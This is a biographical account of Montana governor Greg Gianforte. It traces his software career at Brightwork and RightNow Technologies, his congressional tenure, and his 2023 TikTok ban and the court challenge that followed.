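# Greg Gianforte: from software entrepreneur to governor of Montana

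## Engineering training, Brightwork and RightNow Technologies, 1979–2012

Greg Gianforte (born 1961) is an American engineer, software entrepreneur and Republican politician who became governor of Montana in January 2021 and won a second term in November 2024. He spent about 25 years in the software business before entering politics, and held what was then Montana's only seat in the US House of Representatives from June 2017 to January 2021. When the Montana legislature passes a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it, or return it once with changes he wants (an amendatory veto). If he does nothing for ten days, the bill becomes law without his signature. Two-thirds of the members present in each house can override a veto. The legislature meets in regular session only every other year, so supporters of a failed bill usually have to wait two years to try again. Gianforte signed the Right to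 Compute Act of 2025, which limits how state and local government may restrict the private ownership and use of computing tools.

### Stevens, Bell Labs and Brightwork

Gianforte grew up outside Philadelphia, where his father was an engineer at General Electric's satellite plant. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *KofP prodigy in $1.5B Oracle cloud software deal*, his father recalled a teenager who mended the neighbours' lawnmowers and handed out business cards at the local Radio Shack, offering to write programs. Gianforte finished high school in 1979 and went to Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey. By 1983 he had a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and a master's in computer science.

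Bruce McNair, a Stevens professor, recruited Gianforte to Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. There Gianforte joined the team building StarLAN, a network that let office computers exchange data. Researchers at Xerox already had Ethernet running over coaxial cable in 1973, when Gianforte was about twelve. StarLAN added a way to run an Ethernet-type network over the twisted-pair wire that telephones use, and the engineering standards body IEEE adopted it as a standard in 1986. Montana Press' *Behind the Tech Empire that Launched Montana’s New Governor* is therefore wrong to say that he helped create the world's first Ethernet cables. The mistake probably arose because most office network cables today are twisted-pair.

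Gianforte did not stay long at the labs. McNair told Montana Press that they worked meticulously and slowly and that Gianforte "just got impatient". In 1986, nine years before he moved to Montana, he and his partners started Brightwork Development in a sun room in New Jersey. Brightwork sold tools to administrators of office networks that ran on Novell NetWare, then the dominant software for linking personal computers. One program let administrators at a bank find network faults remotely.

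Gianforte told Mitra (2008), in the interview series *The Montana Mogul*, that Brightwork's product was good but its sales were terrible because nobody would talk to a company without a reputation. So Brightwork rented a 48-foot billboard opposite Novell's headquarters in Provo, Utah, for about $200 a month and displayed its slogan in letters eight feet high. A Novell vice-president called the next day to ask who they were. Gianforte took the call as Brightwork's "PR department", acted surprised that the marketing people had put a billboard in Provo too, and had a distribution deal within six weeks. Novell took $100,000 of the product and tried to return it two months later, but the contract did not allow returns. Brightwork then used Novell's name to get banks and large corporations to listen. The story rests on Gianforte's word, and former Novell employees did not respond when Montana Press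 asked them about it.

Brightwork's main asset was its telephone sales force. Gianforte told Mitra that each new salesperson covered their own cost within 30 days, so the company could grow to 75 sellers without outside money. Some of his figures are inconsistent. He said Brightwork hired five people a month for eight months, which makes 40, not 75. He also said Brightwork was "50% bigger" than McAfee, the anti-virus company that bought it, but he put Brightwork's revenue at $10 million a year and McAfee's at $25 million. He may have been comparing staff numbers.

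McAfee paid about $10 million for Brightwork. One Philadelphia Inquirer article dated the sale to 1995, but another from the same week, *Oracle buys cloud computing firm* (2011), gives 1994. The earlier year is right. Gianforte's biography in RightNow Technologies' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2000), a draft prospectus for investors, lists him as head of Brightwork until 1994 and as McAfee's vice-president for North American sales during that year. McAfee let people download its software freely and then pursued the companies that used it without paying. By Gianforte's account, revenue rose from $25 million to $60 million in a year, largely because of Brightwork's methods.

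In 1995, in his early thirties, Gianforte retired to Bozeman, a Montana college town he knew from boyhood backpacking trips, but retirement did not suit him. He set a goal of creating 2,000 well-paid technology jobs in the town, opened an incubator for local start-ups, and then started companies himself again.

### How RightNow began

RightNow Technologies sold customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep track of and respond to their customers. Gianforte told Mitra that he began in a spare bedroom with $50,000 and a hunch that consumers would use the internet to ask manufacturers the questions that shops used to answer. Before he had a product, he called companies, described software that would put questions and answers on their website and eliminate customer emails, and asked whether they would buy it. When they said no, he asked why, wrote down the reasons,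 and changed the description before calling the next company.

After about 400 calls in one month, he had a list of features that people said they would pay for. He built only those, in 45 days. The first customer was PictureTel, followed by Time Warner. He recalled the price as about $250 a month. The calls were a quick form of market research, since he could find out what people didn't want before spending time programming it.

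Sources disagree on when RightNow Technologies was founded. Gianforte said 1998, The Register (2011) gave 1997, and the company's *2008 Annual Report* also gave 1997 as the year of incorporation. The 2000 prospectus is the best guide, because it was the closest to the events and has balance sheets going back to 1995. According to the prospectus, the company was incorporated in Montana in September 1995, had no significant operations until 1997, and made its first release in November 1997. It had seven customers at the end of that year and 106 a year later. Doug Warner, an engineer who joined in 1999, told Montana Press that the firm started out emailing stock prices to subscribers, which would fit a company that existed before it found its product.

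Gianforte calls this approach bootstrapping, which means building a company with the founder's money and sales revenue, and little or no outside investment. He co-wrote a book about it, *Bootstrapping Your Business*, in 2005. Warner was unimpressed, saying that Gianforte was bootstrapping with millions of dollars. The money was Gianforte's own, from the sale of Brightwork.

The Register reported that the $10 million from McAfee went to Gianforte and his partners together, so his own share was smaller, though very likely still in the millions. Little of it seems to have gone into RightNow at first. Besides the $50,000, Gianforte and an affiliated entity lent the company $100,000 in 1998, according to its disclosures, and it repaid them the next year. In October 1999 he and his wife pledged securities so that a local bank would lend the company up to $500,000. He took no salary before 1998.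 A founder without savings could not have done most of this, so that part of Warner's criticism holds up. But the company was small and frugal, with total assets of $37,000 at the end of 1997.

RightNow raised outside money in December 1999 by selling about $16.1 million of preferred stock to a group that included the venture capital firms Greylock and Summit, some of its own executives and Gianforte himself. Summit invested again a year later. By June 2004 the preferred stock on the company's books stood at $32.4 million, according to RightNow Technologies' *Amendment No. 4 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004). "Bootstrapping" therefore fairly describes RightNow's first two years, when annual revenue grew from nothing to about $2 million, but not the expansion that followed, from 36 employees in March 1999 to 206 in March 2000 and then to offices on several continents.

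RightNow kept one practice from its early days, which was to have customers pay for their whole subscription, typically 24 months, at the start. These payments were in effect interest-free loans from customers. RightNow could use the cash at once, but recorded it as deferred revenue, a debt it worked off month by month. By June 2004 deferred revenue came to $40.8 million, more than the venture investors' preferred stock.

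### A knowledge base that learned from its visitors

Those customers bought a website of answers that kept itself in order. *RightNow eService Center* (Durbin, Warner and colleagues, 2002), written by four RightNow employees, gives the fullest technical description. It starts from two weaknesses of an ordinary list of frequently asked questions: somebody has to keep it current, and visitors cannot find anything in it once it grows long. Their solution was to sort the answers mostly according to visitors' behaviour.

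A company began with a small set of answers to its most predictable questions. Each answer had a "solved count" that rose whenever a visitor opened the answer and rose or fell when a visitor clicked a rating button. The opening page listed answers by solved count, so the most useful ones were usually one click away.

The software also kept a grid of links with one cell for each pair of answers. When a visitor went from answer A to answer B, the number in that pair's cell rose. Anyone who later opened A saw a list of related answers, ranked by combining these numbers with a measure of how many words the texts shared. A new site had no visitor data, so it used the word measure alone.

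Without adjustment, old favourites would stay at the top for ever, partly because they were already there. So the software periodically multiplied the counts by a number below one and weakened the links too. The engineers compared this ageing to an ant trail, which evaporates unless more ants walk it.

In an invented example, an old answer has a solved count of 100, a newer one has 20, and the software multiplies both by 0.9 each week. After a week without visitors, the counts are 90 and 18. The ratio is still five to one, but the gap has shrunk from 80 to 72. If instead ten people a week open the newer answer and nobody opens the old one, the newer answer has 52.8 after five weeks and the old one has 59.0. After six weeks, the newer answer leads by 57.5 to 53.1. Without ageing, it would take nine weeks to overtake the old one. In the long run, an answer with *v* views a week settles at *v*/(1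 − 0.9), ten times its weekly traffic, so the ranking follows recent demand rather than total views since the site opened.

The software sorted answers into folders for visitors who preferred to browse. It used text clustering, which groups documents that share distinctive terms. It picked out the noun phrases in each answer, tried several groupings, scored them and kept the best. It then derived rules from that grouping for filing new answers, and one answer could be in several folders. It sorted everything again after a set amount of change.

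A visitor who still found nothing could write to the company. The software used the message as a search query and could suggest answers from the same cluster, either to the visitor or to the employee replying. The company could publish a good reply as a new answer, so the site expanded to cover the questions people asked.

The software also scored incoming messages for emotion, from angry through neutral to happy, using a dictionary of rated words and a set of grammatical rules. A company could send angry messages to an experienced employee and let the software answer some of the happy ones.

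The consulting firm Doculabs measured the results in 2001 with a "self-service index", the percentage of visitors who found their own answers online and did not send the company a message. Durbin and colleagues reported that the index averaged 87% and ranged from 75% to almost 99% depending on the type of organisation, with telecommunications companies lowest. The index overstates the product's success because it is calculated by subtracting the number of questions sent in from the number of visits, so people who gave up or telephoned are counted as having found an answer.

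The Social Security Administration, the federal pensions agency, is the more informative case. It started with 284 answers, added more than 200 within two weeks in response to users' questions, and levelled off at about 600 after two years. RightNow's engineers reported that the agency's daily telephone calls fell from about 25,000 to 12,500. That is closer to what a customer would want to know, but it is the vendor's figure for one client, and other things may have changed at the agency in those two years.

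By his own account, Gianforte came up with the idea of putting changing questions and answers on a company's website and built the first version. The artificial intelligence was mainly the engineers' work. Warner, a psychology and computer science graduate, pitched his ideas about it at his job interview in 1999, and by April 2000 RightNow Technologies had four patent applications pending on its knowledge base, covering ranking by use and time and the links between items. Gianforte is not an author of the 2002 paper, but Warner credits him with one contribution. When the patent office rejected an application on detecting emotion, Gianforte suggested that they also claim what the software did with the emotion.

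### Share offerings and the sale to Oracle

From the first release, RightNow offered its product as hosted software, which ran on the company's computers and which customers used over the internet for a recurring fee. This was unusual in 1997. Warner remembered driving a server to Billings because the internet connection in Bozeman was unreliable. By March 2000, about half of the customers had chosen hosting, and the others installed the software on their own machines.

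In April 2000 RightNow applied to sell up to $50 million of shares to the public. Gianforte then owned 76% of the company. The offering never happened, probably because technology shares had begun to collapse that March. RightNow had to get through the slump on its venture capital and its customers' advance payments. In 2004 it described its next attempt as its initial public offering.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit or loss |
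|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $0.08 million | $0.03 million profit |
| 1998 | $0.28 million | $0.16 million loss |
| 1999 | $2.0 million | $2.4 million loss |
| 2000 | $11.3 million | $19.6 million loss |
| 2001 | $21.0 million | $15.3 million loss |
| 2002 | $26.9 million | $2.7 million loss |
| 2003 | $35.9 million | $4.1 million loss |

RightNow's operating costs fell by a quarter in 2002 while revenue kept rising, and the company made a small profit in the first half of 2004. That July it planned to sell 6 million new shares at $9 to $11 each, with Gianforte selling 600,000 of his own. Investors would not pay that much, and the price on August 5, 2004 was $7, according to RightNow Technologies' *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2005). At that price, 6 million shares would have raised $18 million less before fees than at $10, the middle of the planned range.

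Gianforte owned 59.4% of RightNow before the offering. His stake had shrunk since 2000 only because the company had issued shares to other people. His 20,034,367 shares in 2000 became 13,356,244 when RightNow exchanged every three old shares for two new ones, and he still held that number in 2004. He also owned half of the partnership that leased RightNow its main offices. Steve Daines, a RightNow vice-president who later became a US senator, owned a quarter. RightNow told investors that the lease terms were no worse than an outsider would have offered.

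In 2008, RightNow Technologies had $140.4 million in revenue and about 1,900 clients, including companies and government agencies. Its profits were less steady than its revenue, and it spent part of that year returning to profitability.

Accounts of RightNow's size often disagree because some count the whole company and others only its Montana employees. In March 2000 it had 206 employees, 150 in Bozeman and the rest in Dallas. Gianforte gave a total of about 700 in 2008. By October 2011 the total was 920, including 700 in Bozeman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Gianforte was still far short of his goal of 2,000 local jobs, counting only RightNow's own employees.

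On October 24, 2011, the business software company Oracle announced that it would buy RightNow for $43 a share, six times the 2004 offering price. Oracle (2011) put the total at about $1.5 billion "net of RightNow's cash and debt". Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had ridiculed cloud computing (the newer name for software that runs on somebody else's machines) in 2008, and the Philadelphia paper credited Gianforte with helping to convert him. This seems generous, since Ellison had changed course before he bought RightNow. The Register noted that Oracle had announced its own public cloud earlier that month.

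Some biographies give the price as $1.8 billion. The figure probably comes from RightNow Technologies' *Preliminary Proxy Statement* (2011), the document that asked shareholders to approve the sale. To work out a filing fee, the company had to state the largest amount that the deal could be worth:

- $1,434 million for the 33.4 million shares in issue
- $155 million for employees' stock options
- $3 million for restricted stock units, another form of staff shares
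- $255 million for notes that lenders could convert into shares

These add up to $1,847 million, which exceeds $1.5 billion by roughly the amount of cash Oracle acquired with the company. RightNow had plenty of cash, having added more than $180 million in 2010 from a sale of convertible notes and its own cash flow. Both figures are defensible, but $1.5 billion is closer to what RightNow cost Oracle.

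Gianforte's own share is less clear. The Philadelphia paper called him a 20% owner, but the directors, executives and other holders who had promised to vote for the deal together owned only about 16.4%. Either his stake was smaller than 20% or the promises didn't cover all of it. Tax returns he released in 2016 show that he had earned more than $243 million since 2005.

Shareholders approved the sale on December 22, 2011, and it took effect on January 25, 2012, according to RightNow Technologies' *Notice of Make-Whole Fundamental Change and Make-Whole Effective Date* (2012). Gianforte, then 50, no longer had a company to run.

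## From business to Congress and the governorship, 2012–2020

After Oracle took over RightNow in January 2012, Gianforte spent four years promoting technology business in Montana before he ran for office. Much of this work was advising new companies. He mentored more than 250 entrepreneurs, according to KSEN's *Gianforte Tours Montana to Promote Telecommuting*, a radio station's copy of what reads like his own press release. David Vap, once RightNow's chief product officer, called him the godfather of Bozeman's technology community in *Before Body Slam, Gianforte Was ‘Godfather’ of Montana Tech* (De Vynck, Weise and Womack, 2017). Vap said that most of the town's two dozen or so start-ups had some connection to RightNow.

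Gianforte also put money into teaching programming, which few Montana high schools offered. According to TMCnet (2014), he helped launch CodeMontana, an online introduction to programming for high-school students, in 2013. He funded a summer program at Montana State University that qualified teachers to give a new computing course. By February 2014, CodeMontana had more than 1,000 students in 140 towns. Gianforte said that computer science enrolment at Montana Tech, a college in Butte, had tripled. CodeMontana can't have had much to do with the increase, since it was about a year old and its students were still in high school.

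In April 2014 he and other executives launched the Montana High Tech Business Alliance, a nonpartisan trade group for technology and high-tech manufacturing companies. He chaired its board until he joined Congress in June 2017. The group eventually had more than 350 member firms, according to its entry in the Montana Chamber of Commerce's directory.

The Alliance's first major publicity was a study by the University of Montana's Bureau of Business and Economic Research (2015). It estimated that the industry would grow eight to ten times as fast as the state's economy and put average pay at about $50,000, twice what the median worker earned. Gianforte chaired the board that commissioned the study, and member companies supplied the information, so the growth estimate is probably optimistic.

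### The case for working from anywhere

Gianforte's favourite argument in these years was that the internet "removes geography as a constraint". He explained it most fully to Tabish in *Starting Up from Scratch*, an interview from about early 2015. He said young Montanans were leaving for well-paid jobs elsewhere, but more and more companies let people work from home, anywhere with an internet connection. A Montana graduate could therefore earn a national salary without moving, and the state did not have to wait for employers to open offices there. Gianforte said Oracle was advertising 800 jobs that somebody in Montana could do, and that his own son worked for Oracle from home. He took the same message on a tour of Montana towns.

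His best evidence was Gallatin County, which includes Bozeman. The county had accounted for 40% of the state's payroll growth the year before, more than $100 million, though he conceded that part of this was construction. The figure also weakens his claim that location had stopped mattering, because a large share of the growth was in one county with a university and a network of former RightNow employees. The new study gave his claim some support, since it found technology companies across western Montana. On balance, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that the internet had made Bozeman a workable place to build a software company.

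Gianforte wanted Montana to concentrate on high-wage industries, and named natural resources, technology, manufacturing and telecommuting. He told Tabish that government was a "zero sum game" that took from one person to give to another, while private business created prosperity.

### The 2016 campaign for governor

In 2012, when Steve Daines, the former RightNow vice-president, was running for the US House, the Montana Democratic Party aired television advertisements claiming that RightNow had grown through public contracts and then moved jobs abroad. Gianforte sued the party for defamation.

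In January 2016 Gianforte entered the race for governor against Steve Bullock, the Democratic incumbent. His business record was his main qualification, and he used it to argue that Montana's taxes were driving employers away. In one speech he said he had discussed a call center with Facebook, and that a state tax had put the company off. A Facebook spokesman denied that the discussions had taken place and said the tax was not the reason. Gianforte stood by his account and said he had talked to a Facebook executive the previous autumn. An informal conversation could explain the disagreement over whether they had talked, but Facebook was in a better position to know why it chose not to come.

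Opponents also used his wealth and business views against him. A recording surfaced of him arguing for replacing state income and business taxes with a sales tax. Critics brought up a 2009 lawsuit in which his company had challenged the boundaries of a public access route to the East Gallatin River, beside his property. His family foundation supported education, business and charity in Montana, but its gifts to conservative Christian groups and a creationist dinosaur museum also became an issue. Bullock won by 50.3% to 46.4%.

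### The 2017 special election and the assault on Ben Jacobs

Ryan Zinke left Montana's only House seat in March 2017 to become secretary of the interior. A Republican convention nominated Gianforte for the seat on the first ballot, with 61% of the vote. He ran as an outsider and technology entrepreneur who supported President Donald Trump. In 2016 he had promised to refuse all money from political action committees, which collect donations for candidates, but he now refused money only from corporate committees. His main opponent was the Democrat Rob Quist, a musician.

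On May 24, the evening before the election, Gianforte assaulted Ben Jacobs, a political reporter for The Guardian, at Gianforte's campaign office in Bozeman. Jacobs had asked him about the Republican health care bill. Alicia Acuna, a Fox News reporter who saw the attack, said that Gianforte grabbed Jacobs by the neck with both hands, slammed him to the ground and began punching him. Gianforte broke Jacobs's glasses, and Jacobs went to the hospital.

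Gianforte's campaign then falsely claimed that Jacobs had grabbed Gianforte's wrist and brought them both down. Jacobs's audio recording and the other reporters at the scene supported Jacobs. Three of Montana's main newspapers withdrew their endorsements.

Gianforte won the next day with 190,520 votes (49.95%) to Quist's 169,214 (44.37%). The result is a poor guide to what voters thought of the assault because many had already voted before it, as De Vynck and colleagues pointed out.

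Gianforte apologized to Jacobs in his victory speech. In a letter on June 7 he accepted that Jacobs had not started the physical confrontation, and he gave $50,000 to the Committee to Protect Journalists as part of a settlement in which Jacobs agreed not to sue. On June 12 Gianforte pleaded guilty to misdemeanor assault. The judge first gave him four days in jail, partly on a work program, but his offense made him ineligible for the program. The final sentence was 40 hours of community service, 20 hours of anger management therapy, a $300 fine with an $85 court fee, and a 180-day deferred sentence, under which the court withheld further punishment as long as he met its conditions.

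De Vynck and colleagues spoke to about a dozen of Gianforte's associates, who said they were shocked by the assault. Susan Carstensen, RightNow's former finance chief, who had backed Quist, said she had seen him lose his temper and become "mean and nasty", but never violent. Gianforte did not consistently stand by his admission. In October 2018 he told the Missoulian's editors that his first statement to the sheriff's deputies, which blamed Jacobs, had been his best recollection of events. That month Trump praised the assault at a rally in Missoula.

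In November 2018 Gianforte won a full term by 51% to 46% against Kathleen Williams, a Democratic state legislator from Bozeman. Polls had shown a close race. The candidates had argued over health care, including Williams's plan to let people buy into Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from age 55.

### Technology policy in the House

Gianforte took his seat on June 21, 2017. His first bill, which would have withheld the pay of members of Congress until they passed a balanced budget, never got a committee hearing. He continued to promote Montana's technology companies and hosted a jobs summit at the University of Montana with Daines, by then a senator. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke there, according to Newstalk KGVO's *UM High Tech Jobs Summit Features Microsoft President*.

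Gianforte sat on the Oversight subcommittee on information technology, which held three hearings on artificial intelligence in early 2018. The witnesses included people from Intel, Nvidia and OpenAI, and the subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and how far government should regulate. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's transcripts of the first hearing, *Game Changers* (2018), and the third do not list Gianforte among those present. His absence was not unusual, since about half of the subcommittee's members missed each of these two hearings, but the transcripts contain no evidence of what he thought about AI at the time.

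He said much more about internet regulation. In 2019 he joined the Energy and Commerce Committee and its subcommittee on communications and technology, whose first hearing that year was about net neutrality. Under this principle, internet providers should treat all traffic alike and not block it, slow it down ("throttling") or give priority to websites that pay. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed such rules by treating internet access as a telecommunications service under Title II of the Communications Act of 1934, the part of the law it had used to regulate telephone companies. The FCC later repealed the rules under a Republican chairman, and House Democrats wanted to restore them.

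At a House hearing on February 7, 2019, Gianforte called the 2015 net neutrality rules "a solution looking for a problem" because the internet had already been open and free for 20 years from 1995. That openness, he said, had allowed him and his wife to build RightNow, one of Montana's largest employers, from a room in their home. He said that one in three Montanans had no broadband and that even a small federal mandate could stop a rural provider from extending its network. He thought everyone in the room opposed blocking and throttling, but he argued that "the internet of 2019 is not the rotary phone of 1934" and that Congress should pass a permanent, light-touch law so that the rules did not change with each administration (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Preserving an Open Internet for Consumers, Small Businesses, and Free Speech*, 2020).

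He oversimplified the history. The FCC had issued open-internet principles in 2005 and rules in 2010, and lost in court over both. The comparison with telephones was also overstated, because the FCC had exempted internet providers from more than 700 of Title II's regulations. Republicans reasonably replied that a later commission might apply those regulations after all and start setting prices.

Gianforte used his remaining time to question Joseph Franell, who ran Eastern Oregon Telecom, a small provider. Franell had already testified that the 2015 rules cut off his access to capital, and Gianforte asked what that meant in practice. Franell answered that he now had the money to lay fiber to 800 or 900 homes in three remote communities without a government subsidy. Without capital, he said, he could only maintain what he had. When Gianforte asked, he also confirmed that his network served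 schools and rural hospitals.

This is direct evidence from a business that the rules affected, but other providers had a different experience. At the subcommittee's next net neutrality hearing, on March 12, Gregory Green of Fatbeam, an Idaho-based fiber company, said it had done very well since 2015 and that bringing the rules back would not change its plans (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Legislating to Safeguard the Free and Open Internet*, 2020). In February, Michael Powell, the head of the cable industry's trade association, had offered a more basic explanation, although he opposed Title II. He said that sparsely populated places bring in too little revenue to cover the cost of building a network. If he was right, lighter regulation would help a little but leave many of Gianforte's constituents without broadband.

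Gianforte attended the March hearing on the Democrats' Save the Internet Act. The bill would have written the 2015 rules into law, made the exemptions permanent and barred the FCC from setting prices, which would have provided some of the stability he had asked for. But it would also have restored the FCC's power to act against "unjust and unreasonable" practices, which was hard to reconcile with the light-touch regulation he supported. In February he had not said who should enforce the law he wanted or what should happen to a provider that broke it.

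### Other work in Congress

Much of Gianforte's other work concerned land and natural resources. He chaired the Oversight subcommittee on the interior until Republicans lost their majority in the 2018 elections, and introduced legislation to end protection for more than 800,000 acres of federal land that the government was studying as possible wilderness. He opposed Trump's steel and aluminum tariffs because he feared retaliation against Montana's farm exports, but voted with Trump's position about 93% of the time. In December 2020 he and 125 other House Republicans signed a brief supporting Texas's lawsuit contesting Trump's loss in the presidential election. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case because Texas had no legal standing to challenge how other states ran their elections.

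### The 2020 election for governor

Term limits prevented Bullock from running again in 2020. Gianforte won the three-way Republican primary with 53% of the vote, and Tim Fox came second with 27%. In November he faced Mike Cooney, Bullock's lieutenant governor. Gianforte won by 328,548 votes (54.43%) to 250,860 (41.56%), although several forecasters had called the race a toss-up.

He lost Gallatin County, where he had built RightNow and which was his showcase for the technology economy, by 44% to 52%, and Missoula County by a much wider margin. He won the election with votes from Yellowstone County (which includes Billings), the Flathead in the northwest, and rural counties where he often took more than 70%. He became Montana's first Republican governor since 2005. Republicans also held every other statewide office under the state constitution and a majority in the legislature, a combination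 they had last held in the 1920s.

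## First term as governor: foreign apps, privacy and digital infrastructure, 2021–2024

Senate Bill 419 of 2023, which banned the video app TikTok throughout Montana, drew more attention than any other technology measure of Gianforte's first term. Attorney General Austin Knudsen wrote the bill, and Senator Shelley Vance, a Republican from Belgrade, sponsored it. Gianforte tried to widen it, then signed it unchanged. A federal judge blocked it a month before it was due to take effect.

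### The ban on state devices

Gianforte's own first step was a narrower order, issued in a memo of December 16, 2022, *Prohibiting the Use of TikTok on State IT Infrastructure*. He told state agencies to remove TikTok from government phones and computers and block it on the state network, and he barred firms doing business for the state from using it. He cited a warning from the FBI director and wrote that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, took far more data than a video app needs and offered it to the Chinese Communist Party.

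On January 3, 2023, Gianforte (2023) made the same argument in a letter to the Board of Regents, which runs the state's universities. The university system blocked TikTok on its campus networks that month. Neither side in the later lawsuit objected to the TikTok ban on state computers.

### What Senate Bill 419 prohibited

SB 419 went much further because it applied to privately owned phones. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Banning TikTok in Montana* (2023) prohibited TikTok from operating anywhere in the state and prohibited app stores, such as Apple's and Google's, from offering it there. Each time someone opened the app, or had the chance to open or download it, counted as a separate violation. TikTok and the app stores, but not users, would be liable for $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each day it continued.

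TikTok estimated that more than 380,000 people in Montana, about a third of the population, used the app each month. If each of them had opened it once, the penalties would have come to $3.8 billion. The law excused a company that could not reasonably have known a user was in Montana. It would become void if ByteDance sold TikTok to a company that was not from a country the federal government lists as a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia.

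The preamble justified the ban on the grounds of Chinese espionage and on the grounds that videos encouraged minors to try dangerous stunts, such as cooking chicken in cold medicine. The bill passed the Senate by 30–20 and the House by 54–43. Twenty Republicans voted against it and three Democrats voted for it, according to Montana Free Press' *2023 Capitol Tracker* (2023).

### Gianforte's wider wording

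On April 25, 2023, Gianforte's attorney, Anita Milanovich, sent Knudsen, Vance and legislative leaders the text of a possible amendatory veto. The draft from the Montana Governor's Office (2023) dropped the references to TikTok and China. It prohibited any social media application from operating in Montana if the application collected personal data and allowed that data to reach a foreign adversary or anyone located in an adversary's country. Each transfer would be a violation.

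Gianforte's draft would have required the state to prove that data had gone to somebody in a country such as China, whereas SB 419 required it to prove only that TikTok was available. A transfer to ByteDance's own staff in Beijing would probably have met the draft's requirement.

The draft also removed the penalties on app stores. This addressed an objection from CCIA (2023), a technology trade group, which had asked Gianforte to veto the bill partly because it said the stores could not feasibly comply. The change did less to address the concerns of NetChoice, another trade group. In *Montana SB 419—TikTok Ban Veto Request*, Szabo (2023) accepted that a government could ban apps on its own devices but objected to a ban on private ones.

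According to Dietrich's *Gianforte signals he’ll sign TikTok ban — but prefers changes first*, Milanovich wrote that Gianforte was "prepared to sign the bill as is" and would return it only if the group agreed on the changes. Knudsen and Vance preferred the original bill. The House had already rejected a nearly identical amendment from Katie Sullivan, a Missoula Democrat, by 48–51. Most of the opposition came from Gianforte's fellow Republicans, who voted 50–17 against it, while Democrats voted 31–1 in favor.

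His office later explained, accurately but incompletely, that the legislature had adjourned before it could consider his amendments. LegiScan's history of the bill, *Ban tik-tok in Montana* (2023), records no formal return with amendments and shows that the bill reached him only on May 9, after the session. By then he could no longer use an amendatory veto. He had also told the bill's supporters that he would sign it anyway, which gave them little reason to compromise.

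### The signature and the evidence

Gianforte signed SB 419, Montana's TikTok ban, on May 17, 2023. In his office's *Governor Gianforte Bans TikTok in Montana* (2023), he called the Chinese Communist Party's use of TikTok to spy on Americans "well-documented". This overstated the evidence. GBH's *Montana becomes the first state to completely ban TikTok* (2023) noted no direct evidence that the Chinese government had ever accessed the app's user data. Critics pointed to Chinese laws that give the government access to companies' customer records. Those laws are good reason to consider TikTok a risk, but they don't show that the spying had happened.

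Montana later cited a news report in which a former ByteDance executive alleged that Chinese Communist Party members had a "god credential" for viewing Americans' data. TikTok answered with sworn statements that China had never asked it for American users' data and that it would refuse if asked.

On the day he signed the bill, Gianforte applied his wider policy to state government, which he could do without the legislature. His memo *Expanding TikTok prohibition to all social media applications that provide personal information* (2023) barred state employees and contractors from using social media applications that gave data to foreign adversaries. It took effect on June 1 and named CapCut, Lemon8, Telegram, Temu and WeChat as examples, although Temu is a shopping app.

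### The constitutional case

TikTok and a group of Montana users sued Knudsen, whose department would have enforced the ban. One of the users, Carly Ann Goddard, posted videos about ranch life and had 101,000 followers on TikTok and 157 on YouTube. Another, Heather DiRocco, earned between 10% and 30% of her income through the app. Virginia and 17 other states filed a brief supporting Montana, while civil liberties and technology industry groups supported the challengers.

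On November 30, 2023, Judge Donald Molloy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a law from taking effect while a case continues. In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), he found that the challengers would probably win on three separate grounds.

The first issue was free speech. Montana argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the state was regulating harmful conduct, namely data harvesting. Its lawyers said a state could ban a radio that caused cancer, even though the radio also carried speech. Molloy was not persuaded, because SB 419 named a single company and closed a place where more than 300,000 Montanans expressed themselves. The law also stopped TikTok from selecting and arranging videos, which the First Amendment protects just as it protects a newspaper's editing.

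The challengers wanted Molloy to apply strict scrutiny, under which a government restriction must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. He thought Montana had the better argument on this point and used a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, burden not substantially more speech than necessary, and leave open other good ways to communicate.

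He concluded that the ban would probably fail even this test:

- Foreign policy was not Montana's business, and the state had produced no evidence that its real purpose was consumer protection.
- A total ban was an axe where the Constitution required a scalpel. It would also achieve little, since China could buy Montanans' data from brokers or steal it, and minors could find dangerous videos elsewhere.
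- The users had testified that they could not reach the same audience on other platforms, and the state offered nothing to contradict them.

Molloy also pointed out that the same legislature had passed a general privacy law, which he treated as a sign that Montana could protect people's data without a ban. This is one of the weaker parts of his reasoning, because a privacy law can let people refuse the sale of their data but can't stop a foreign government from ordering a company to hand it over.

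The second ground was federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The Constitution leaves foreign affairs to the national government, and statements about China by the bill's supporters counted against it. Knudsen had told legislators that China saw war with the United States as inevitable and was using TikTok as an "initial salvo". Federal officials were also negotiating with TikTok over national security, and Molloy thought a state ban would interfere with the talks.

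The third ground was the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade with other countries and among the states. Courts also read it as limiting state action even when Congress has not acted. Montana had not shown that the law's local benefits justified its burden on interstate business, and the law openly discriminated against a company because of its ties to China.

Molloy did not accept all of the challengers' arguments. He thought the ban was probably not a prior restraint (an order forbidding speech in advance), because users could still post on other platforms. He also rejected their argument that the president's emergency economic powers preempted the law.

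Gianforte's draft would have been easier to defend on free speech grounds, since it applied to every social media company and penalized the transfer of data. But it still relied on the list of foreign adversaries, so Molloy's objections about foreign affairs and trade would probably have applied to it too.

### How the TikTok case ended

Montana appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In April 2024, Congress passed its own law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a nationwide ban on the app. Gianforte welcomed the law, and the Ninth Circuit put Montana's case on hold while TikTok challenged it.

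The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the federal law on January 17, 2025. Lawfare, a legal publication, had argued after Molloy's decision that his reasoning favored a federal ban, and it was right about the outcome. Congress has the powers over national security and foreign trade that Montana lacked. In *Governor Gianforte Statement on U.S. Supreme Court TikTok Ruling* (Montana Governor's Office, 2025), Gianforte said Montana was proud to have acted first.

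President Trump postponed enforcement several times until TikTok completed a deal on January 23, 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the American business, according to Route Fifty's *The first-in-the-nation TikTok ban that wasn’t* (2026). The other large investors are Silver Lake, a private equity firm; MGX, an Emirati investment company; and Oracle, which bought RightNow.

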